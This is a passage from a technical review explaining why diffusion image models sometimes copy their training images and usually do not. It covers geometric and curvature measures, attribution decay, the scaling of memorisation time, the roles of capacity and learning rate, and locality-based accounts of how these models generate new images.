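Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2024) offer a single explanation for these causes in *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*. They assume that images lie on a surface whose dimension can differ from place to place. The local intrinsic dimension at an image is the number of independent ways the image can change and still be plausible. In the model, an exact copy has dimension zero, and a template reproduced in different colours has a small positive dimension. The dimension therefore also covers partial copies, which can be far from any training image in pixel distance.

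Ross and colleagues compare the model's dimension with that of the population. If the model's is smaller, the model has overfitted, and more data or a better network could help. If both are small, the model is correct but still reproduces particular content, which they call data-driven memorisation. For example, any accurate model would produce little variation for the prompt "The Great Wave off Kanagawa". Better generalisation would not help in this case, so the remedy is to change the data.

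Duplicates belong to this second group. If independent draws from a population return exactly the same image with positive probability, that image has a probability of its own, like one face of a die, and its local dimension is zero. Conditioning also fits, because a prompt adds constraints and can never increase the dimension:

$$\mathrm{LID}(x\,|\,c)\le \mathrm{LID}(x).$$

A very specific prompt may also have few matching training images, which makes overfitting more likely. However, the dimension is informative about copying only if the model's surface roughly coincides with that of the real data.

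The dimension may fall in stages during training. *From Gist to Verbatim* (2026) describes training CogVideoX-2b, an open video model, on single clips. At first the scene and its motion became fixed while details still varied with the starting noise, so an octopus waved its tentacles in the same way but had a different body each time. With more training, the model produced the same clip from any starting noise. The paper shows only a few examples, but they suggest that a model can copy motion before it copies frames.

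### Finding the copied part of an image

The local dimension measures how many ways an image can vary, but not where in the image the variation occurs. Kim and Lee describe two 64-by-64 images, each with 64 degrees of freedom. In the first, these degrees of freedom change the shape, pose and lighting of the whole picture. In the second, they change only the pixels in one 8-by-8 patch. The other 4,032 pixels are fixed, so only the second image contains a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of the training data.

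To locate the fixed pixels, Kim and Lee use the curvature of the log-density, the matrix $H=\nabla_x^2\log p(x,t)$. It determines how uncertain the clean image is once the noisy one is known:

$$\mathrm{Cov}\,[x_0\,|\,x(t)=x]=\frac{\sigma^2(t)}{m^2(t)}\big(I+\sigma^2(t)H\big).$$

If a pixel can take only one value, its variance is zero, and the formula gives $-H_{ii}=1/\sigma^2(t)$, the largest possible curvature. The curvature is lower when the pixel can vary, so $-H_{ii}$ should be highest in the parts of the image that the model copies.

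The curvature is also high where a prompt asks for a black background, because the pixels there are fixed, though not by memorisation. Kim and Lee therefore subtract the curvature of the same model without a prompt. This leaves only the certainty that comes from the prompt, where they expect overfitting to appear.

Kim and Lee compared their maps with known copied regions in Stable Diffusion, measuring overlap as the shared area divided by the combined area. On version 1.4, the raw curvature scored 0.52, no better than marking the whole image as copied. The difference scored 0.95, compared with 0.56 for an earlier method based on the network's attention to the prompt. On version 2.1, the earlier method did better when the test included images without copies (0.96 against 0.87). Kim and Lee suggest that the plain floors in those pictures make the task easy for the earlier method. Their method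 doesn't detect copied styles or faces, because copying these does not fix individual pixels.

Two later papers refine the signal. *TACO* (2026) finds that the curvature of memorised samples rises sharply towards the end of sampling, and combines measurements from several late steps. *JaRS* (2026) needs no comparison model, because it measures how the denoiser's output for one pixel depends on all the input pixels. In a smooth region of 100 pixels, the denoiser roughly averages them, so each input pixel contributes 0.01, for a total of 1. In a copied region, the output is a stored value, and the contributions add up to 0. A pixel's effect on itself is tiny in both cases, so only the sum distinguishes them.

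### Influence is not the same as copying

A generated image can depend on a training image without resembling it. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, measure this dependence directly. They generate an image, remove one item from the training data (a single picture, all pictures of one person, or all works of one artist), and generate again from the same noise. They repeat this for every item and call the largest change in the image the counterfactual radius. A small radius means no single item changed the image much.

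Retraining a model for every item would take too much compute, so Dai and Gifford average the predictions of several smaller diffusion models. They train a different combination of these models on each item, and remove an item by dropping every model trained on it. Because no two items share a combination, at least one remaining model has trained on each of the other items. The number of models needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. For example, twenty models give 184,756 different combinations of ten.

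They trained 24 such ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images. The average radius fell as a power of the training set size, a pattern they call attribution decay. The power law fitted the changes in pixels well ($R^2=0.85$) and the changes in meaning less well ($R^2=0.59$). The decay also appeared for people and artists, with text prompts, and when they removed a fixed fraction of the data instead of a single item. To check the ensembles, they retrained 1,280 ordinary models on handwritten digits, leaving one image out each time. The radius was also smaller for these models with 1,024 training images than with 256.

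The decay also makes an image's similarity to a training image poor evidence that the model learned from it. Dai and Gifford attributed each generated image to its nearest training image, then removed that training image and regenerated the picture. With large training sets, the new picture was often still closest to the removed image, although the model could no longer have learned from it. One generated landscape closely resembled an eighteenth-century painting by Thomas Jones, but it barely changed when they removed all of Jones's work.

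A sample can copy a training image that has little influence on it, and an image can strongly influence a sample without being copied. Under the exact empirical score with distinct training images, every sample is a copy, and removing the copied image changes the result completely. If that image occurs twice and one occurrence is removed, the sampler can still return the same picture. The output is then a perfect copy with a radius close to zero, so a low radius doesn't show that an image is new.

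This matters for copyright because, Dai and Gifford suggest, unattributable output could undermine a claim that the model had access to a particular work. In Yavuz's (2026) column, *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Dai calls it ironic that, if training itself is infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is". A near-exact copy of a substantial portion of a work can meet Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition even if duplicates make each occurrence dispensable, because the definition does not depend on whether the output would change without the work.

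Dai and Gifford conclude that attribution to a single image, person or artist is practically impossible for current commercial models. They extrapolate from datasets of at most 162,770 images to about a billion. Their conclusion is about averages, and they acknowledge that large models still occasionally generate near-identical copies. They also conjecture that removing duplicates from the training data, which generally reduces copying, could make the remaining output easier to attribute, because fewer images would repeat the same information.

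## How do training time, model size and step size hold back copying?

Each step of gradient descent changes the network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on a batch of training images. This moves the network towards the empirical score, but training may end before it gets there. The network may also have too few parameters to represent the empirical score, or the steps may be too large for it to settle there. Researchers have proposed each of these as the reason most trained models don't copy, and the evidence is strongest for training time.

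### Good samples come first and copies later

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) followed networks through unusually long training runs. They trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 celebrity portraits, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels and converted to greyscale. Their standard network had 4 million parameters, and each batch held 512 images, or the whole dataset if it was smaller. At 40 points during training, they generated 10,000 images and counted copies with the one-third rule. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the means and covariances of two sets of images in a classifier's feature space. A low FID means that the generated images, as a group, resemble real ones.

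The FID reached its lowest level after about 100,000 steps, whatever the number of training images $N$. Copies appeared later, at a memorisation time that grew in proportion to $N$:

$$\tau_{\text{gen}}\approx 100{,}000\ \text{steps},\qquad \tau_{\text{mem}}\approx 300\,N\ \text{steps}.$$

By this estimate, a network trained on 1,024 images produces its first copies at about 307,000 steps. None of its samples were copies at 190,000 steps, and 47% were at 1.62 million. With about 330 images, copying starts just as the network becomes able to generate good pictures, and with fewer images it starts before then. With 32,768 images, copying should start only after 9.8 million steps, which leaves a very wide range of safe stopping times.

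At low noise, the losses on training images and unseen images first fell together, but later the training loss kept falling while the loss on unseen images rose. The training time before this split was also proportional to $N$, and the split always came some time before the first copies. A network has to fit the empirical score quite closely before its samples end at training images.

Bonnaire and colleagues found that the memorisation time grows in proportion to $N$ even when every network has seen each of its images equally often after a given number of steps. They tested this on datasets of 128 to 512 images by using the whole dataset at every step. With batches of 512, a network sees each of 1,024 images 32 times as often as it would see each of 32,768, so repetition could have caused the linear growth. They found the same growth on synthetic data from two Gaussians in eight dimensions.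 On that data, it also held with Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter, although both times came much earlier.

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found the same law in much larger networks. They trained networks with about 500 million parameters on between 2,048 and 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. After 262,144 steps, the share of copies ranged from 1% for the largest dataset to 100% for the smaller ones. When they stopped the run on 16,384 images at its memorisation time, the network produced no copies and had its best FID, 5.4. The memorisation time also grew linearly with dataset size in a text diffusion model and in Stable Diffusion 2.1 fine-tuned on small sets of captioned images.

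In another experiment, Favero and colleagues trained two networks, each on its own set of 2,048 portraits, with no picture in both sets. Given the same starting noise, the networks generated nearly identical faces until the memorisation time. As training continued, each network's outputs moved closer to its own training set. What a network learns early in training therefore depends very little on which images are in its training set.

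Stopping training before the memorisation time prevents copies, but the samples are good only if the dataset is large enough. Favero and colleagues showed this with strings from an artificial grammar, where a program can check every rule. The model needed about 4,096 strings to learn all the rules. With 256 strings, it produced valid strings only once it had begun to copy. With 16,384, it produced new strings that were mostly valid, and copying started later.

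### Why copying takes longer with more data

Bonnaire and colleagues derived both times in a model simple enough to solve. The data are Gaussian with $d$ coordinates, and the network has one hidden layer of $H$ neurons:

$$s_A(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt H}\,A\,\phi\!\Big(\frac{Wx}{\sqrt d}\Big).$$

The matrix $W$ is random and stays fixed, $\phi$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately, and only the matrix $A$ learns. This is a random features model. Because the output is linear in $A$, the loss is quadratic in $A$, and gradient descent with very small steps has an explicit solution. Let $U$ be the $H\times H$ matrix of average products of the neurons' outputs over the noised training data. Along an eigenvector of $U$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the distance between $A$ and its final value shrinks with training time $\tau$ like

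$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{2\sigma^2(t)\,d}{H}\,\lambda\,\tau\Big).$$

The network therefore learns faster in directions with larger eigenvalues. Bonnaire and colleagues computed the eigenvalues in the limit where $d$, $N$ and $H$ all go to infinity in fixed proportions. If $H$ is much larger than $N$ and $N$ is much larger than $d$, the eigenvalues form separate groups. In the table, $v^2$ is a constant that depends on $\phi$ and the noise level but not on $N$.

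| Number of eigenvalues | Approximate size at low noise | Time to learn these directions |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ | of order $H/d$ | independent of $N$ |
| $N$ | $v^2H/N$ | $N/(2d\,\sigma^2v^2)$ |
| $H-N-d$ | close to zero | no effect on either loss |

The population score of Gaussian data is a linear function of $x$, and the $d$ fast directions are enough to represent it. While the network learns them, the training loss and the test loss both fall. There are as many slow directions as training points, and learning them lowers the training loss but raises the test loss. The time needed to learn the slow directions is proportional to $N$ and does not depend on the size of the network. If $N$ exceeds $H$, the network cannot represent the empirical score well enough to memorise, however long it trains.

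Favero and colleagues trace the factor $N$ to the shape of the empirical score. Within a distance of about $\sigma$ from each training point, the empirical score points steeply back to that point, and a smooth population score has no such feature. The network must learn this feature separately around every training point. But only a fraction $1/N$ of the noised training data lies around any one point, so each feature has only a weak influence on the gradient. For kernel regression, which approximates the training of very wide networks, they obtain the lower bound

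$$\tau_{\text{mem}}\gtrsim\frac{N}{\sigma^{\nu}} .$$

The exponent $\nu$ depends on how smooth the functions are that the network learns easily. It is 2 for random features, in agreement with the table, and 1 for the kernel of networks with the ReLU activation, $\max(0,x)$. Halving the noise level therefore quadruples the time needed in the first case and doubles it in the second. In simulations with one hidden layer, the time grew as the bound predicts, even when the network also learned its features. For large image networks, the linear law is still an empirical finding.

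### From a small dataset to a large one

If the memorisation time is proportional to $N$, a developer can measure it on small datasets and calculate it for a large one. Favero and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, fitting a power law to the memorisation times for datasets of up to 2,048 images. Their prediction for 16,384 images was within 12% of the measured time.

We can carry the calculation much further with the 300 steps per image that Bonnaire and colleagues measured. Carlini and colleagues, in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), put Stable Diffusion's training set at 160 million images, which gives

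$$\tau_{\text{mem}}\approx 300\times1.6\times10^8=4.8\times10^{10}\ \text{steps}.$$

Bonnaire and colleagues took about 50 hours to run 2 million training steps on two graphics processors. At that speed, their small network would take nearly 140 years to reach the memorisation time.

This calculation assumes that the exponent of $N$ is exactly one over a 4,900-fold increase from their largest dataset. An exponent of 0.9 would shorten the time by a factor of 2.3. The calculation also assumes that the images are distinct and have no captions, and everything else stays the same. Changing the model matters more than a small change in the exponent. When Favero and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion further on 8,192 images, they stopped after 8,192 steps to avoid copying, which is one step per image instead of 300. Developers would therefore have to measure the multiplier again for each network,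 optimiser and kind of data.

The memorisation time grows with the dataset when measured in steps, but not when measured in epochs. One epoch takes $N/B$ steps with batches of $B$ images, so $300N$ steps are $300B$ epochs. With $B=512$ this is 153,600 epochs, whatever the size of the dataset. A developer who trains on a larger dataset for the same number of epochs therefore completes the same fraction of the memorisation time. The linear law protects large models because developers train them for few epochs.

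### How much can the network store?

An older explanation, proposed by Yoon and others, is that diffusion models generalise when the network is too small to memorise the training data. Gu and colleagues suggested that this was why their standard model did not copy the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. They measured the effect of size by effective model memorisation, the largest training set for which at least 90% of generated samples are copies. Making the network two and a half times as wide, with 219 million parameters, raised this from about 1,000 images to about 5,000. Adding layers increased it only up to a point. It was between 1,000 and 2,000 images for a very deep network with 138 million parameters, so the number of parameters alone does not determine how much a network copies. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) also reports that, on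 synthetic data, larger networks copied more and adding training points reduced copying.

However, a small network may only be slower to memorise. Bonnaire and colleagues compared networks with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters and found that the number of training steps needed to generate good images and the number before copying began were both inversely proportional to the network's width. An experiment that gives every network the same amount of training therefore can't distinguish a network that is unable to memorise from one that hasn't memorised yet.

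Baptista and colleagues varied training time and network size in very small problems. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 20 points in the plane for between 5,000 and 300,000 epochs, and measured the share of generated samples within 0.1 of a training point. (The average distance from a training point to its nearest neighbour was 0.43.) This share rose with the number of epochs. It also rose with network width when they trained networks of width 8, 32 and 128 for 200,000 epochs each.

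A network that predicts the noise also produced more copies than one that predicts the score directly, at every width and training time. Dividing the predicted noise by $\sigma(t)$ makes the score grow without limit as $\sigma(t)$ approaches zero, as the empirical score does. A network that predicts the score directly has to learn this growth.

Their other dataset consisted of 64 by 64 pixel black images with a white square. The first version had two images, one with the square at the top left and one with it at the bottom right. A U-Net produced some new and noiseless pictures after 6,000, 10,000 and 20,000 epochs, but after 50,000 epochs every sample was one of the two training images. Baptista and colleagues then varied the number of parameters from about 10,000 to about 10 million. They generated 100 samples every 1,000 steps, rounded each pixel to black or white, and counted exact matches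 with the training images. Every network eventually produced only copies, and the larger ones did so sooner. The results were similar with eight training images. Using a smaller network therefore delayed copying but didn't prevent it, although two pictures of a square are little to store even for the smallest network.

Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, made the capacity explanation precise enough to test. Their data come from a mixture of $K$ Gaussians, and their model is also a mixture, with $M$ components that can be placed anywhere. With $M=K$, the model can represent the population exactly. With $M=N$, where $N$ is the number of training points, it can put an infinitely narrow component on every point, which gives the empirical score. For $M$ between $K$ and $N$, it can store only $M$ of the training points. The researchers hypothesise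 that a trained model copies if storing $M$ points gives a lower training loss than the population denoiser.

A rough calculation for a single Gaussian in high dimension shows how many points a model would have to store. Let each coordinate have variance $\gamma^2$. At noise level $\rho$, the population denoiser has a mean squared error of $\gamma^2\rho^2/(\gamma^2+\rho^2)$ per coordinate. A model that stores $M$ points has almost no error on those. For any other training point it returns a wrong one, with an error of about $2\gamma^2$. The two losses are equal when

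$$2\gamma^2\Big(1-\frac MN\Big)=\frac{\gamma^2\rho^2}{\gamma^2+\rho^2}.$$

This gives $M=0.75N$ at $\rho=\gamma$ and $M=0.9N$ at $\rho=\gamma/2$. A model therefore has to store most of the dataset before copying gives it a lower loss than the population denoiser.

Buchanan and colleagues calculated the model size at which the two losses cross, and models trained by gradient descent switched from new samples to copies at very nearly that size. This is good evidence for the hypothesis in mixture models, where $M$ is known, but there is no simple way to count how many images a U-Net could store. The hypothesis also compares only two final states, so it does not predict how long a network that can memorise will take to do so.

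### Large steps and sharp minima

Gradient descent can also fail to reach a minimum because its steps are too large. For the loss $\frac12\lambda\theta^2$ with one parameter $\theta$, a step with learning rate $\eta$ replaces $\theta$ by $(1-\eta\lambda)\theta$. Repeated steps approach the minimum at zero only if $\lambda<2/\eta$. With $\eta=0.1$, the limit is 20. At $\lambda=15$ each step halves the distance to the minimum, and at $\lambda=25$ each step increases it by half. With many parameters, the same limit applies to the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, which measures the sharpness of the minimum.

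*Taking a Big Step* (Wu, Marion and colleagues, 2025) argues that the empirical score corresponds to such a sharp minimum. At low noise, the slope of this score varies widely. For training points at $\pm1$ and $\sigma=0.1$, it is about $-100$ at each training point and $+9{,}900$ halfway between them. A network can produce such sharp bends only with parameter values where small changes to the parameters greatly affect the loss.

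They prove a result for one-dimensional data, a network with one hidden layer and a single low noise level. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest gap between training points. If the data keep nearly their original scale and

$$\eta>\frac{4096\,\sigma^2}{N^2\Delta},$$

then the training loss at a stable minimum cannot come arbitrarily close to the loss of the empirical score. The threshold falls with $\sigma^2$, so any fixed learning rate exceeds it at low enough noise.

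However, the theorem guarantees only a tiny distance from the empirical score. The bound depends on how large the network's weights may be. If the limit on the weights follows the rule that Wu and colleagues suggest for letting the network represent the empirical score, the guaranteed excess loss shrinks like $\sigma^{20}$. The theorem therefore rules out exact convergence but does not show that the remaining error is large enough to prevent copying.

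Their experiments show a much stronger effect. They trained a network on ten points in the plane. The generated samples lay close to the training points when the learning rate was 0.05, but looked like draws from a Gaussian fitted to the training data when it was 2. The runs with small learning rates had proportionally more epochs, so the difference doesn't only reflect how far training had got. A large learning rate pushes the network towards a linear function, and a linear score generates a Gaussian. That was correct here because the ten points came from a Gaussian, but a Gaussian fitted to photographs would not produce realistic pictures.

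### Changing one setting at a time on CIFAR-10

Marion and Wu tested these explanations together by training U-Nets with class labels on subsets of CIFAR-10. They varied four settings one at a time and recorded when the test loss began to diverge from the training loss, which they took as the start of memorisation. They measured fidelity mainly by the sliced Wasserstein distance, computed on image features from the same kind of network that the FID uses. This distance is found by projecting two sets of points onto many lines and averaging the Wasserstein distances between the projections.

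| Setting | Range | Start of memorisation | Best fidelity before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 2,048 to 16,384 | later, in proportion to the number of images | better with more images |
| Parameters | 3 to 201 million | sooner in larger networks | better in larger networks |
| Batch size | 16 to 128 | sooner, in proportion to the batch size | better with small batches |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.0004 | sooner, but less than in proportion to the rate | better with high rates |

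The first row confirms the linear law. Larger datasets also made the share of copies rise more slowly once copying had begun. In the second row, a larger network memorised sooner, but its best samples were better, while a smaller dataset made them worse. This difference is hard to explain by the ratio of network size to dataset size alone, because by that ratio a larger network should act like a smaller dataset.

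The effect of batch size conflicts with the earlier experiments. If doubling the batch halves the number of steps until memorisation, then memorisation depends on how often training uses each image. Bonnaire and colleagues ruled this out in experiments that used the whole dataset in every batch, and Favero and colleagues found that batch size made almost no difference in small networks. Marion and Wu used Adam, but Bonnaire and colleagues also found linear growth with Adam and full batches, so the optimiser alone probably doesn't explain the conflict. Small batches give noisy estimates of the gradient, and larger ones may speed up learning only until that noise becomes unimportant.

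Marion and Wu found that high learning rates delayed memorisation relative to the distance that training had covered. This effect is in the direction that Wu and colleagues predict, but their theory describes where training finally settles, and Marion and Wu saw the benefit long before the network settled.

In Marion and Wu's experiments, the distance between generated and real images fell, rose and fell again, a pattern known as double descent. They had expected it to fall until memorisation began and then rise. In the middle phase, the network had a low training loss, but the distribution of its generated images was far from that of real ones. The FID also showed double descent. Marion and Wu see the same pattern in the FID curves of Bonnaire and colleagues, most clearly for 1,024 images.

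In supervised learning, double descent means that a large model's test error can fall again after a peak, even though its training error has already reached zero. That can't be the explanation here, because the distances to the training and test images rose and fell together. Marion and Wu checked whether the network learns some noise levels before others, but found no meaningful pattern in the losses. They did not see double descent in similar experiments on ImageNet, so it may depend on the dataset.

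The FID on training images and the FID on test images stayed nearly equal even when the network was copying. The two sets come from the same population and lie close to each other, so by the triangle inequality no set of generated images can be much closer to one than to the other. A developer who compares the two FIDs will therefore not notice copying.

### Is the absence of copying explained?

Marion and Wu consider the question of why large models don't copy their training data "largely resolved". In their view, memorising a large dataset takes longer than any reasonable training budget allows, so training always stops early enough. Experiments with large networks support this view. A network with 500 million parameters can memorise thousands of images, but it generates new ones if its developers stop training in time, so limited capacity can't be what prevents copying in such cases.

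Limited model size may still be part of the reason why some networks don't copy. Gu and colleagues trained on each dataset for the same number of epochs, so the number of steps grew in proportion to $N$. If the only obstacle were the linear law, under which the number of steps before copying starts is proportional to $N$, copying should have started at about the same epoch for every dataset. But within 4,000 epochs, their network copied visibly with 5,000 training images and hardly at all with 10,000 or 20,000. With all 50,000, it produced no copies even after 12,000 epochs. The linear law also describes only when copying starts, not how far it goes, and Bonnaire and colleagues found that the final share of copies varied with $N$ too. They expect each network to have a maximum dataset size that it can memorise, however long it trains. They have not located this limit for U-Nets, because their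 estimates of it kept rising as they trained longer.

When Gu and colleagues gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images a unique label, most generated samples were copies, which is evidence against a strict capacity limit. But the labelled network has extra parameters for each label, and it can look up an image by its label instead of recognising it from a noisy version. The result therefore doesn't show that the unlabelled network could have stored the same images.

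The linear law also applies to a typical image, while the copies found in commercial models are mostly of unusual ones. By Favero and colleagues' argument, the time to memorise an image that occurs $k$ times falls from about $N/\sigma^\nu$ to about $N/(k\sigma^\nu)$, because the image makes up a share $k/N$ of the noised training data. An image with 1,000 copies in a dataset of 160 million would need as much training as an image that occurs once among 160,000. A model whose training ends far short of its memorisation time can therefore still have memorised some of its training images.

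Early stopping also does not explain why the function a network learns first generates realistic new images instead of blurred or meaningless ones. Researchers who see the network's architecture as the main cause are mostly trying to answer this question, which Marion and Wu regard as the more pressing one.

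## What do networks learn instead of the exact solution?

Training usually ends before a network reaches the empirical score, but this alone doesn't determine which function the network has learned. Its samples look like new photographs rather than damaged copies of training images, so it must differ from the empirical score in a particular way.

### Does a random target prevent copying?

In flow matching, the training target is the velocity $y-z$ of a single line from noise to data, which equals the empirical velocity $v_N$ only on average. Vastola (2025) suggested that this randomness in the target helps networks generalise.

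To measure how random the target is, Bertrand and colleagues drew 256 pairs of noise and CIFAR-10 images and compared the directions of $y-z$ and $v_N$ at points along the line joining each pair. The directions were almost the same from before $t=0.2$ onwards, because by then one training image has nearly all the weight in $v_N$. On a two-dimensional dataset they align much later, so experiments in low dimension exaggerate the role of randomness.

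To reduce the randomness at earlier times as well, they replaced $y-z$ with an average over $M$ training images, weighted as in $v_N$. The $M$ images always included $y$, which keeps the estimate unbiased. With $M$ between 128 and 1,000, the FID on CIFAR-10 and CelebA was no worse than with the usual target, and it improved slightly as $M$ grew. The FID doesn't detect copying, so this is only indirect evidence that the networks still generated new images. But if the networks generalised because of the randomness, reducing it should have made the results noticeably worse.

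The network may instead fail to fit $v_N$ for some other reason. Bertrand and colleagues trained a U-Net with 34 million parameters on between 10 and 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and measured its distance from $v_N$ at different times. The network fit $v_N$ closely with 10 images, but with larger datasets it failed to do so, mainly around $t=0.15$ and near $t=1$. The late failure is unsurprising because $v_N$ becomes infinitely steep between training points as $t\to1$. The early failure occurs at about the collapse time, when a single training image comes to dominate the weighted average.

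To separate the effects of the two failures, Bertrand and colleagues followed $v_N$ exactly until a time $\tau$ and the trained network from then on. For $\tau$ up to 0.2, the images were as far from the training set as samples from the network alone. For $\tau$ of 0.4 or more, they were almost the same training images that $v_N$ alone would have produced. The new images therefore result from the early failure. The experiment also shows that a network can generate new images from pure noise but still return a copy if it starts close enough to a noised training image.

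### Fitting the score in some places and not in others

*Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to where the training inputs lie. In high dimension, the noised versions of a training image $x^{(n)}$ lie in a thin shell of radius $\sigma\sqrt d$ around $m(t)x^{(n)}$. On ImageNet, the shells of different images hardly overlap during the last four fifths of sampling. Inside a shell, the empirical score points to the training image at the centre. Outside the shells, the training loss has almost no influence on the network's output.

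A sampler that is heading for a new image has to leave the shells. Suppose the new image is at distance $L$ from the nearest training image. The noise is nearly orthogonal to the line between the two, so by Pythagoras the noisy sample's distance from the shell's centre is about

$$\sqrt{\sigma^2d+m^2L^2}.$$

The sample's distance from the centre is close to $\sigma\sqrt d$ at high noise. When $\sigma\sqrt d$ has fallen to $mL$, the sample is 41% further from the centre than the shell is. Song and colleagues measured the ratio of the sample's distance to the shell's in a large ImageNet model and found that it rose above 1 after only a few sampling steps.

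Song and colleagues also compared four models of increasing size. Larger models were closer to the empirical score inside the shells and further from it along their sampling trajectories. The researchers call this selective underfitting. When they added noise to a training image and had the largest model denoise it, the model returned the original image unless the noise was very strong. Any good denoiser can remove slight noise, even from images it wasn't trained on, so the recoveries from heavy noise are better evidence that the model had stored its training images.

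Song and colleagues varied where networks learned the score while keeping the score itself fixed. They computed the empirical score of a small set of ImageNet images and trained networks to match it on noised images from a larger set that contained the small one. When the two sets were the same, as in ordinary training, the networks generated new images. As the larger set grew, the networks increasingly copied the small set. This held for every architecture they tried. The networks could therefore represent a score that leads to copies, but they avoided it in ordinary training because they were not trained to match it between the shells of noised images that surround the training images.

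The experiment explains why the network can generate new images, but not why they look like photographs. Many functions agree inside the shells, and most would generate nonsense. Song and colleagues do not explain how the network learns one that generates realistic images.

### Two networks that learn the same denoiser

With enough training images, the function a network learns seems to depend little on which images it was trained on. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, trained pairs of U-Nets on non-overlapping sets of celebrity portraits, then generated images from both networks using the same starting noise. With up to 100 portraits each, the networks copied their own training images. With 1,000, the samples resembled training images but were distorted. With 100,000, the two networks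 generated nearly identical faces that matched no portrait in either set.

Before the memorisation time, Favero and colleagues saw the same agreement with only 2,048 portraits per network, so these sizes are not universal thresholds. In both experiments, the learned function hardly depended on individual images. The agreement doesn't prove that the generated faces follow the population distribution, because two networks of the same design can make the same mistake.

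To describe the learned function, Kadkhodaie and colleagues used the denoiser's Jacobian to examine how its output responds to small changes in the input. Their networks use the ReLU activation and have no additive constants, so the output is exactly the Jacobian times the input. The Jacobian is approximately symmetric, so it has orthogonal eigenvectors $e_k$ of unit length, with eigenvalues $\lambda_k$. If $b_k$ is the component of the noisy image $y$ along $e_k$, the denoiser's output is

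$$D(y)=\sum_k \lambda_k\, b_k\, e_k .$$

The denoiser thus splits the noisy image $y$ into patterns $e_k$, keeps those with $\lambda_k$ near 1 and removes those with $\lambda_k$ near 0. If the set of patterns is fixed and $a_k$ is the strength of pattern $e_k$ in the clean image, the best factor is

$$\lambda_k=\frac{a_k^2}{a_k^2+\sigma^2}.$$

At $\sigma=1$, a pattern with strength 3 in the clean image is multiplied by 0.9, and one with strength 0.5 by 0.2. This works well if a few strong patterns make up most of the image. By contrast, at low noise the exact empirical denoiser returns the same image for every input near a training point, so its Jacobian there is practically zero.

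In the trained networks, the patterns were waves that followed the contours of the image and filled its smooth areas. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call them geometry-adaptive harmonic bases. The patterns adapt to each noisy image, so they also suit images outside the training set.

Photographs alone can't show whether these harmonic patterns come from the data or the network, so Kadkhodaie and colleagues also used artificial images. Some had smooth regions separated by smooth contours. Harmonic patterns are known to be nearly optimal for denoising such images, and the networks denoised them almost as well as possible. Other images came from a low-dimensional surface, where the best denoiser keeps only the directions along the surface. The networks kept these directions but also kept some unnecessary harmonic patterns, which made their denoising worse. So the preference for harmonic patterns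 must come at least partly from the network or its training.

This preference for harmonic patterns may be specific to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) finds further evidence of it in convolutional U-Nets. Transformers, which use attention layers to connect distant parts of an image, do not appear to share it. Since transformers also generate new images, harmonic patterns can't fully explain how networks do so.

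### Images assembled from patches

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) derive a formula for a denoiser that generates new images without a trained network. They start from two properties of convolutional networks, locality and translation equivariance. Locality means that the output at a pixel depends only on a patch of the input around it. Translation equivariance means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

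Locality changes the least-squares problem behind the empirical score. An unrestricted denoiser can choose a separate output for every noisy image, but a local one must give the same output at pixel $p$ for all images that agree on the patch $\Omega_p$ around it. Minimising the loss for each patch separately gives

$$D(x,t)_p=\sum_n w_n^{(p)}\,x^{(n)}_p,\qquad w_n^{(p)}\ \propto\ \exp\!\Big(-\frac{|x_{\Omega_p}-m(t)\,x^{(n)}_{\Omega_p}|^2}{2\sigma^2(t)}\Big).$$

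The local denoiser has the same form as the empirical denoiser, except that each pixel has its own weights, which depend only on the patch around it. One corner of the sample can therefore converge to one training image and the opposite corner to another. Adding equivariance extends the weighted sum to patches from every position in the training images. Equivariance without locality produces much less novelty, because the denoiser can only generate shifted copies of whole training images.

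Kamb and Ganguli prove that if the sampler converges smoothly, each pixel of the final image equals the central pixel of the training patch closest to the patch around it. They call the result a patch mosaic. In their simplest example, the training set is one black image and one white image, and the patches are 3 by 3 pixels. Every pixel of a generated image must then be black or white and match the majority of its patch. Vertical stripes two pixels wide satisfy this rule because six of the nine pixels in each patch have the same colour as the central one, but stripes one pixel wide violate it because only three of the nine do. Two training images can therefore produce a huge number of different pictures.

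To compare the formula with trained networks, Kamb and Ganguli needed a patch size for each noise level. They calibrated it on the networks and found that it shrinks from large patches early in sampling to less than about five pixels at the end. They gave the formula and the network the same starting noise and compared the two images pixel by pixel. For convolutional networks on four datasets, the median $r^2$ (the share of the variation in pixel values that the formula accounts for) was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the dataset and network. The formula also reproduced some of the networks' errors, such as trousers with three legs. These errors can occur because parts of an image more than a few pixels apart develop independently at the end of sampling, so nothing ensures that trousers have two legs.

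The agreement was weaker for a U-Net with attention layers. On CIFAR-10 the median $r^2$ was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the exact empirical score. This network often seemed to produce a coherent object where the formula produced a mosaic. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, an earlier paper by Niedoba and others, independently proposed a similar account and also found that a combination of local empirical denoisers imitates trained networks.

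### Does locality come from the network or the data?

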